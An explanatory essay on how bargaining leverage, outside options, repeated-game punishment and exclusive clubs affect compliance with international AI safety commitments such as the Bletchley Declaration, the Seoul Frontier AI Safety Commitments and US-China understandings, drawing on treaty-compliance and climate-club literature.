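# How bargaining leverage affects compliance with international AI safety commitments

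## What has been promised, and what gives one party leverage over another

International AI safety commitments are public promises by states and companies about how they will build, test, release or use advanced artificial intelligence. The companies that matter most are developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2023 governments and developers have made at least six sets of such promises, and only one of the six is backed by a law with fines. Officials and researchers disagree about who could get the parties to keep the others. Some trust broad voluntary agreement. Others want a smaller group of states to make access to its markets and technology conditional on safety. Still others would begin with a bargain between the United States and China, and some doubt that outside pressure can work at all.

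### The main commitments since 2023

| Date | Commitment | Who promised what, to whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies, then eight more, promised the US government that they would test models before release, guard unreleased models against theft and help users recognise AI-generated content | None |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU promised one another cooperation on AI risks | None |
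| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments, and the public, that they would publish safety frameworks and act on them | None |
| 10 July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign promise the European Commission that they will follow set practices on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety | None in the code; fines under the EU's AI Act |
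| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies promised the US government internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None |
| September and November 2026 | US-China understandings | The two governments promised each other talks, a channel for reporting AI incidents and human involvement in military decisions | None announced |

The White House commitments set the pattern for much of what followed, in which a government brings companies together and they make promises that no statute requires them to keep. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported on the second round, in which Adobe, Nvidia, IBM and five others made promises similar to the earlier ones from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

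The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, hosted by the British government. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) lists both the United States and China among the parties. The declaration has the widest membership of the six and some of the loosest wording. On what developers owe the public, the governments only "encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency" (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*).

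The Seoul commitments are much more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws and policies, lists sixteen companies, from Amazon and Anthropic to the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. It sets out what they must do in eight numbered paragraphs. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model exceeds a set level of risk.

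The companies must assess the risks of a model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, explain how they arrived at them, and give examples. They must describe the safeguards that will keep risk below those thresholds and set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches one. The strongest promise in the document is that, "in the extreme", a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can bring the risk under the threshold. The remaining paragraphs require the companies to keep improving these methods, give named people the responsibility and resources for them, report publicly on progress, and explain what part governments, academics and others play in checking adherence.

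The wording leaves each company much discretion. The company chooses its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. It may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, but it should still share the details with trusted parties such as its home government. It may also change its approach as the science develops, if it explains the change publicly. A closing definition adds that it "should be possible" to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but the text appoints no assessor and attaches no consequence. The only item an outsider could check against a date was whether a company had published its framework before the Paris summit.

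The EU, by contrast, ties its voluntary code of practice to a binding law, the AI Act. Signing the code is one way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, still has those duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

The two entries for 2026 return to the earlier pattern. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the White House Accord is not legally enforceable, although its text leaves open the possibility of later legislation. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The US and China have promised each other even less. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the September agreement, under which they will "exchange views on risks and benefits"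 and set up the incident channel. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes the November understanding on military decisions.

### Keeping a promise and changing conduct

Compliance is conduct that matches what a party promised. Effectiveness is how much the promise changes the party's conduct from what it would otherwise have been. If a developer already tests every model for a month before release and then promises to do so, it complies fully from the first day without changing its conduct.

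At the Seoul summit, leading AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks "unless they have already done so", according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind four days before the summit opened, so these three had already met the duty to publish when they signed. The promise may still have affected them, for example by making it more embarrassing to withdraw a framework later, and it may have led companies without frameworks to publish them. But a count of published frameworks does not separate companies that published because of the promise from those that had already published.

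A developer can also break a commitment and still change its conduct a good deal because of it. For example, it might promise outside testers ten weeks with each new model and give them six, when it would have given them one without the promise.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that a treaty works. If they are right, better evidence comes from promises to do things that states would not otherwise do, which are also the promises where leverage can affect compliance.

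### Dependence and outside options

Leverage is the ability to make another party worse off, or to withhold something it wants, without losing more than one is willing to lose. It comes from the other party's dependence, which trade volume measures poorly. A state may buy nearly all its advanced chips from one supplier but depend on it very little, if a second supplier is ready to sell chips that are almost as good.

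One party's leverage over another depends on the other's outside option, which is what it can get if no deal is made or the deal collapses. If V is the value to a buyer of continued access to a supplier's goods, and W is the value of the buyer's outside option, the most the supplier can take away by cutting the buyer off is V − W. For example, if V is 100 and W is 70, the supplier can threaten a loss of 30. If the buyer then builds its own industry and W rises to 90, the threatened loss falls to 10, even though the supplier's goods are as good as before.

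American officials have recently given quite different impressions of how large W is for China. President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that if the United States did not sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the same day his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese chipmaking was "probably many years behind". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he also spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. Neither remark is a measurement, but if Bessent is right about the gap, W is low today and American leverage is therefore large. The missing orders suggest that China is accepting worse chips now to raise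 W later. Leverage of this sort tends to shrink with use, and can shrink earlier if the target sees the threat coming.

Carrying out a threat also hurts the party that makes it. A supplier that cuts off a customer loses the sale, and a target that expects the supplier to back down will discount the threat. Divisions inside a government strengthen that expectation. KJZZ, for example, described Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as favouring chip sales to China and Bessent as more hawkish. The supplier usually depends on the target too. American manufacturers rely heavily on rare-earth metals that Chinese firms refine, so Beijing can withhold those in return.

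The party that receives a promise may not be the one with leverage over the party that made it. Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, but of the sixteen companies on the original list, nine have their headquarters in the United States, two in South Korea and none in Britain. A home government can pass a law that binds a developer wherever it sells, while a foreign government can harm the developer only within its own market or by withholding something the developer needs from abroad. The developer can weigh that loss against the burden of complying.

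### Two parties, a few, or all

The number of parties at the table affects both what they can agree and what they can threaten.

In a bilateral negotiation, each side knows whom to hold responsible for a breach, and the two can tie a concession on one subject to a concession on another, which is called issue linkage. The US-China understandings of September 2026 covered enough subjects to make linkage possible. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the AI dialogue was part of an eight-point consensus that also included a $30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts, though nothing in that account suggests that either side made one depend on the other. A bilateral deal does not bind third countries, and it requires both parties to prefer a bargain to the status quo. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported an argument by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations,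 a former US National Security Council official, that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. A state that expects to catch up without a deal has a good outside option and will not concede much to get one.

Universal negotiations are open to every state. In March 2024, for example, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a non-binding resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A universal agreement leaves no outsiders to exploit it, but reluctant states can water down the text before it passes. Benefits that go to everyone are also hard to withhold from a state that breaks the agreement, and punishment is difficult because each member would rather another member bore the burden.

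Small-group negotiation lies between the two, and the summits produced examples of it as well as the broad declaration. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries, the EU and leading developers issued a joint statement on safety testing. *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023) does not list China among the governments, although China had joined the wider declaration the day before. Six months later, the same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

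Unlike a universal body, a small group of states can become a club, which gives its members benefits and denies them to outsiders. The ten countries and the EU negotiated among themselves but have not formed a club, since a state outside the group lost nothing definite by staying out.

### When a party keeps its promise

A simple calculation, based on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 approach to crime, connects leverage with compliance using three quantities. G is what a party gains by breaking its promise, such as an earlier product launch or money saved on testing. L is what it would lose if punished, and p is the probability that it is caught and punished.

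Take the payoff from keeping the promise as zero. A party that breaks the promise pockets G and faces an expected loss of p × L, so on average it comes out with G − p × L. Keeping the promise is at least as good when that figure is zero or less, that is, when

p × L ≥ G.

Let G = 10 and L = 40. Then p must be at least 10/40, or 0.25, for a party that cares only about these quantities to comply. At p = 0.2 the expected loss is 8, which is less than the gain, so the party breaks its promise. At p = 0.3 the expected loss is 12, so it complies. These numbers and all those in the rest of this section are illustrative, since nobody has measured G, L or p this precisely for an AI commitment.

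If the punishment is cutting off access, L can be no larger than V − W, so a better outside option lowers that limit. In the earlier example, the loss fell from 30 to 10 as the buyer built up its own industry. With G still at 10, the required p rises from one third to 1. If the outside option improves any further, no amount of inspection will satisfy the condition.

The probability p is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that punishment follows detection. If each is one half, p is 0.25 and the condition just holds. If those who hold the leverage would use it after only one in five detected violations, p cannot exceed 0.2 even with perfect detection.

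The developers' early promises to Britain illustrate the second weakness. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) repeated a report by Politico that three of four developers had yet to provide the pre-release testing access they had agreed to at Bletchley. Journalists had detected the shortfall, but the promise included no penalty that the British government could apply. Secrecy can also prevent detection. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described a voluntary American framework for reviewing frontier models. Because its rules are private, a company's customers and rivals cannot tell when the company breaks them.

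L can be above zero even without legal penalties, because a developer that breaks a public promise may lose customers or staff, or may provoke the legislation it hoped to avoid. Full compliance can also mean little. If a developer would have done the promised thing anyway, G is zero or negative, and the inequality holds even without detection or punishment. This was true of the three developers that had published their frameworks before Seoul, but only for the promise to publish.

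The calculation so far treats the promise as a single decision. States and developers meet again and again, and this makes available a punishment that requires no court and no fine, because the injured side can stop keeping its own promise. Game theorists study the situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Imagine two states that have each promised to refrain from some dangerous kind of training, and that decide afresh in every round whether to keep their word. The symbols are these:

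- T, the temptation, is what a party gets in a round when it breaks the promise and the other keeps it.
- R, the reward, is what each gets when both keep it.
- P is what each gets when both break it.
- δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the weight that a party gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It is lower for an impatient party, and for one that doubts whether there will be a next round.

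T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. (A fourth payoff, for the party that keeps its promise while the other breaks it, is the lowest of all but drops out of the calculation.) Suppose that each side keeps its promise until the other breaks it, and from then on breaks its own in every round. A party that always complies receives R now, δR in the next round, δ²R in the one after, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A party that breaks its promise now receives T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

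R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, so each party must value the next round at least half as much as the present one. At 0.5, compliance and a breach are each worth 6. At 0.6, compliance is worth 7.5 and a breach is worth 6.5.

P corresponds to the outside option discussed earlier, since it is what the parties fall back on when the agreement fails. If a party can live comfortably with an unrestrained race, say at P = 2, the required δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. A larger temptation also raises it. If a short lead in AI is worth much more than the model first assumed, so that T = 9, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

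Slow detection also makes compliance harder to sustain. If a breach goes unnoticed for k rounds, the cheating party collects T in each of them, and the condition for compliance becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs and a two-round delay, δ must be at least about 0.71.

The weakness of the threat in this model is that it requires the injured side to keep breaking its own promise forever, even though both sides would do better to resume cooperating. A party that expects to be forgiven after a round or two has much less to lose by breaching than the formula implies.

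## The case for broad voluntary agreements backed by openness

In the models above, a party breaks its promise because it expects to gain more than it loses. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that few breaches of international agreements happen this way, and that most states mean to keep the agreements they sign. It attributes the usual failures to vague terms, a lack of money or expertise, and the time that change takes, which reporting and practical help can address but punishment mostly cannot. Supporters of broad AI agreements reason in much the same way.

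### How persuasion is supposed to work

Chayes and Chayes took it as a working assumption that states tend to comply, because this directs attention to the methods that officials use in practice. They gave reasons for finding the assumption plausible but did not claim to have proved it. They saw no sensible way to score a record like that of Iraq, which had invaded Iran and Kuwait while respecting its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

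Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule unless someone makes a case for departing from it, and open violation is hard to justify to colleagues. States also choose what they sign, and negotiations can last for years and involve the ministries that will later carry out the agreement, so the final terms tend to be ones the parties can accept. Breaching a treaty also provokes more anger than the same act would without one. If the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence without a treaty on the subject, the United States would have responded with a limited military or political move. Building it in violation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have endangered all cooperation between the two countries for years.

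Vague terms cause disputes, but treaties contain them because drafters cannot foresee every case and often settle a disagreement with a phrase that each side can read its own way. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along the "periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. Chayes and Chayes recommended better procedures for settling such disputes.

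States that fail to comply because they lack capacity need technical and financial help. By 1991, only about half the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without assistance, and a fine would not have helped them do so. Rich states can lack capacity too, especially when keeping a commitment depends on the conduct of private firms, as it does with AI. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both governments wanted to stop such exports.

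Compliance also takes time. A government that has promised to cut pollution must pass a law, write regulations and then enforce them, so an observer who looks too early may mistake a delay for a breach. Regular reporting shows whether the government is still moving in the right direction.

For the cases that remain, Chayes and Chayes described a process they called jawboning, which removes excuses for not complying. The other parties ask a state to explain its conduct, and in practice it has to give some reason. They clarify the rule if the state says it is unclear, and offer help if the state says it lacks the means to comply. They examine any other justification in public and in private. By the end, a state with an honest difficulty has either solved it or persuaded the others to accept it. A state that meant to cheat has no explanations left and must either conform or defy the rule openly,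 which is uncomfortable even for a powerful government.

Chayes and Chayes's main example is a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow maintained that the radar tracked objects in space and so fell outside the ABM Treaty. After years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. But the United States had also tied the matter to progress on future arms control agreements, so Moscow faced leverage as well as argument. Japan joined a moratorium on whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. Chayes and Chayes reported both the linkage and the threat, and they would still allow coercion in egregious cases, but they thought such cases too rare to be the main concern of those who design agreements.

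The Seoul commitments, for example, let each company set its own threshold for intolerable risk. A developer could set the threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it, and it would be hard to call this a breach. A shared definition of severe risk would make that choice harder to defend, a public testing body would address the complaint that no good test exists, and published reports would let governments and customers compare the developer with its rivals.

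But part of the argument does not carry over, because Chayes and Chayes were writing about treaties between states, and the sense of legal duty they described is weak or absent when a company makes a non-binding pledge. They did think non-binding texts could have some force. They saw the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which created no legal obligations, as one of the human rights agreements that helped bring about the revolutions of the 1980s in Eastern Europe.

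### What the AI forums do

None of the broad AI forums can punish anyone. They work on shared definitions, testing skills and reporting.

The summits have made the most progress on definitions. At Bletchley, governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by about a hundred experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026, describe risks without recommending policies. Governments have supported the summits' own statements less consistently. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. A year later in New Delhi, more than eighty countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration, but its initiatives were all voluntary and it dealt more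 with spreading the benefits of AI than with severe risks.

Government AI safety institutes, which test models and study how to test them, formed an international network in November 2024. The founding members came from nine countries and the EU, but not China. Several institutes have since tested the same models and compared results. In early joint tests, they found that small differences in method could change a model's score, so a promise to keep risk below a threshold is hard to check until testers agree on how to measure that risk. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to AI measurement, evaluation and science.

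The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs the scheme closest to what Chayes and Chayes had in mind. The scheme grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The published answers make companies easier to compare. But participation is voluntary, and because the OECD does not audit the answers, a company can describe its practices more favourably than they deserve.

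The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with non-military uses of AI and cannot impose rules. The first is a scientific panel of forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states. The Assembly scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

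### Why include everyone

These results are modest, and supporters accept them partly because they value wide membership in itself. Chayes and Chayes thought that when breaches of an agreement are endemic, the original bargain probably did not reflect the interests of those who have to live under it. A bargain is especially likely to neglect the interests of states that had no part in it. In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Most of these countries have no frontier developers and little leverage, but their citizens use the models and could be harmed by an accident involving one.

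Large negotiations let such states combine. In the UN talks on the Law of the Sea, landlocked and geographically disadvantaged states, including Switzerland and Uganda, formed a bloc that held a crucial position. Small island states did something similar in the climate talks. Wide membership also makes shared definitions more useful, since a developer that sells in a hundred countries would find it much easier to complete one form of report than many. But taking part helps weak states only to a limited extent. A new American administration found the Law of the Sea text unacceptable and derailed it after more than ten years of negotiations.

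China says it prefers the UN to smaller groups. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for equal rights to develop AI and supported a new governance institution within the UN framework. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. This preference suits China's interests, since the UN gives it a large audience of developing countries, while American-led groups often leave it out. The United States, by contrast, told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

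### Military AI and the veto

States have discussed AI weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further approval once a person activates them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explained that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons. However, the CCW has no protocol on them, although it has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the parties' review conference in November 2026, an expert group had reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be binding.

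The CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal. Before the conference had discussed any weapons, Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the session had to adjourn. Russia, Israel and the United States all opposed binding rules, and the United States proposed non-binding guidelines instead, which would take five years to develop.

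Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They reached this compromise after 4 a.m. on the final night, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and did not settle whether the result will be binding.

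Far more states want binding rules than oppose them. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cited a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. A majority vote would probably have started them, but it could not have made Russia or the United States sign any resulting agreement.

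Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. But according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention. This weakens the case for openness more than the two-year delay does, because Chayes and Chayes expected states to improve when others examined their conduct, and here the parties could not agree on how to hold the review.

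Two other forums on military AI avoid the veto by letting each state choose whether to sign. The first is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. About sixty states endorsed its "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's document, and both the United States and China declined. The second is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Nearly sixty states have endorsed it, but China, Russia and India have not. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions at a bilateral meeting, outside all three forums.

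### The objection that the promises are shallow

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with their agreements and that punishment is rare, but denied that the same would be true of harder agreements. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that the orchestras that rehearsed less chose easier music.

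States can choose easy agreements in the same way. Such agreements lack what Downs and his co-authors called depth, the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

They then worked out how the punishment an agreement needs varies with its depth. Two states begin with tariffs of 100 percent and promise each other equal cuts. If one cheats, the other raises its own tariff again for a number of periods. A state that cheats keeps its own protection while enjoying the other's low tariff. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of keeping the agreement. If the weight on the next period's payoff is 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures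 depend on the assumed payoffs, but the main result, that agreements demanding more need heavier punishment, does not depend on tariffs.

Chayes and Chayes would also predict high compliance with little punishment, so Downs and colleagues tested the two views by looking at how much agreements had required. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms agreement, allowed the two sides' weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. World trade rules required more over time, and their enforcement grew stronger. Under the older rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling against it. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they made rulings take effect unless every member voted to reject them. At the CCW, by contrast, one objector can stop everyone else.

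They also found deliberate cheating that neither confusion nor lack of means could explain. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 percent larger than announced under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. Better reporting might have exposed such breaches earlier, but the other parties would still have had to decide how to respond.

Both sides cite the history of oil pollution at sea. From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but captains widely ignored the limits because nobody could watch them. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance came close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes stressed that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues replied that officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a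 day. The new rule made detection easier and punishment heavier at the same time, so the case cannot show which of the two raised compliance.

Chayes and Chayes kept a place for formal enforcement in the worst cases, although Downs, in a later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, described his opponents as thinking it almost irrelevant. The two sides disagree about how common those cases would become if agreements required more. The Seoul commitments include promises at both extremes of difficulty. Publishing a safety framework is easy for a developer. A developer that withholds a finished model because no safeguard can contain its risks could lose its lead, and a good record on publication is weak evidence that a developer would do so. Even on the easier promises, developers' records have been uneven.

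### Whether shallow agreements deepen

Supporters of the broad approach can accept most of this and reply that deep agreements begin as shallow ones. Chayes and Chayes gave the ozone treaties as an example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required only cooperation on research, the exchange of information and some coordination of policy. Two years later, as scientists came to agree on the damage, the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their consumption of the main chemicals by 2000. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that consumption by 2000. European agreements on air pollution developed similarly, from a general promise to cooperate in 1979 to limits on sulphur in 1985 and nitrogen oxides in 1988. On this view, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are early steps towards agreement on the science, and binding limits could follow.

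The ozone case is weaker support than it first appears. Downs and colleagues cited research concluding that the Montreal Protocol largely formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. The protocol also restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so it did not rely on openness alone. Many regulatory treaties let a large majority of parties change technical rules for everyone, whereas the CCW requires consensus for every step.

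Downs and colleagues conceded that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement. They expected further progress to require more enforcement, because each step makes cheating more profitable, but they accepted that new technology, changing prices and new ideas can reduce the temptation to cheat. In trade, they thought such changes had done more for compliance than dispute procedures and enforcement combined. If safety testing became much cheaper, or a serious accident changed what governments wanted, AI agreements might deepen without threats. A growing commercial or military advantage from being first would have the opposite effect.

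Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi AI summit added stricter limits on severe risks to those that developers had accepted in Seoul. This is only weak evidence against the approach, since the first international conference on the ozone layer took place eight years before governments signed even the Vienna Convention. But AI developers release new models every few months, so an agreement that takes as long to develop may come after the systems it was meant to govern have been released.

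Downs and colleagues suggested another way to deepen an agreement, by admitting only states that will rarely need to break the rules and letting them set stricter ones for themselves. This would mean giving up universal membership, at least at first. They did not know whether governments have to choose between a deep agreement and a wide one.

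## The case for a smaller group that makes access conditional on safety

A small group of willing states can agree on stricter rules than a universal body can, but the danger may come from a developer in a state that never joined. To influence that developer, supporters of such a group would have its members adopt a market-access condition, which lets a product or company into their combined markets only if it meets a stated requirement. Members could also set similar terms for exporting the chips that only their companies make. Neglecting safety would then cost a developer money even if its own government required nothing of it.

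### The free-rider problem

A state that makes its developers test their models thoroughly bears the delays and lost sales, while people everywhere benefit from the lower risk. Each state therefore has a reason to leave the testing to others, which economists call free-riding. They have studied it closely in climate policy, where a country that cuts its emissions bears the full expense but gets only a small part of the benefit.

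*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, models countries that differ only in size and care only about their own income. In the model, a country acting alone charges its polluters only for its own share of the worldwide damage from carbon dioxide, which equals its share of world output. If one more ton does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of world output charges $2.50, because the other $22.50 of harm falls on foreigners. Averaged over countries of realistic sizes, the price is about 12 percent of what would be best for the world.

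Voluntary cooperation improves on this only slightly. Two countries gain by agreeing to count each other's losses when they set a price. But each new member raises the agreed price further above what any member would choose alone, which makes leaving more attractive. Nordhaus found that when all countries are identical, no voluntary group larger than three is stable.

Nobody has measured γ or θ for AI. A careless developer's home country might suffer much of the harm itself, which would give it more reason to regulate than the countries in Nordhaus's model have. But the incentive to free-ride remains for any danger that crosses borders, such as a stolen AI model or a pathogen someone designs with AI.

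### Nordhaus's club

In the repeated game described earlier, the injured side punishes a breach by ending its own cooperation. Under a climate agreement, this would mean polluting more, which also harms the punisher. Nordhaus instead proposed a club whose members would keep a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and penalize non-members by charging a uniform tariff on all imports from them. A small tariff can benefit the members, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers.

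He tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if joining raises its own income. He combined four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough for every region to join. At $50, a tariff of 5 percent achieved more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff.

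In Nordhaus's example, the United States decides whether to join when the carbon price is $25 and all other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, joining would cost it $11.9 billion a year in emissions cuts and spare it $10.7 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $1.2 billion. Staying out would cost only $0.3 billion and still spare it $7.3 billion in damage, a net gain of $7 billion, so it would be better off outside by $8.2 billion. With a 4 percent tariff, staying out would cost it a further $15.6 billion in trade, enough to reverse the decision. Joining would also bring a trade gain of $36.7 billion, because the United States could then levy the tariff on the remaining outsiders. Its total advantage from joining would be $44.1 billion a year.

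Nordhaus also ran the model with no tariff, starting with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. In every simulation, the agreement collapsed and countries did only what they would have done alone.

The club with a $100 carbon price struggles because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive without increasing the penalty for staying out. Downs and colleagues found the same problem in deep agreements.

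Nordhaus found that a more obvious kind of tariff, based on the carbon emitted in making each imported good, is much weaker because many emissions come from making things that countries do not trade. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a duty on carbon content would hardly affect its power stations. The main proposals for AI clubs resemble this weaker tariff because they restrict trade in AI and related goods but not an outsider's other exports.

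No group of countries has adopted Nordhaus's uniform tariff, so the practical evidence that exclusion works comes from agreements on other subjects.

### The ozone treaty and the money-laundering lists

The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members extended to finished goods. The treaty required members to list products containing ozone-depleting chemicals. Members that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-members, according to Brack, a researcher on the protocol's trade rules. A non-member that could show it met the limits faced no restrictions.

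The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that such penalties were important to the protocol's success. Barrett (2000) explained that a state can decline to join a treaty, or join and then not comply. Penalties for breach don't stop states from staying out, since a state that never joined has broken no promise. Heavy penalties for members alone may even encourage states to stay out. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett concluded that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance.

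The ozone trade ban made staying out more expensive with each country that joined, because outsiders had fewer places to buy and sell. It also discouraged chemical makers from moving to countries without limits. Brack found that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. Enforcing the ban cost members little, since imports from outsiders would have undercut their own producers. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, according to the OECD. But the protocol also created a fund to help poorer countries comply, so the trade ban was not the only incentive to join.

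Barrett warned in 2008 that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a general climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases. This suggests starting an AI club with a narrow rule, such as one on models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The ozone treaty also showed a limit to what importers can check. It required members to consider banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a chemical solvent. In 1993 they decided such a ban was not feasible.

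The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, puts pressure on countries that are not members. Its assessors check whether a country has the recommended laws and whether those laws work. It puts countries that do badly on a public "grey" list or, in the worst cases, a "black" list. The FATF cannot fine them, but banks abroad examine their payments more closely, which makes trade and borrowing slower and more expensive. In 2000 and 2001 the FATF named 23 non-member jurisdictions as uncooperative. By the end of 2006 it had removed them all, after they changed their laws or practices.

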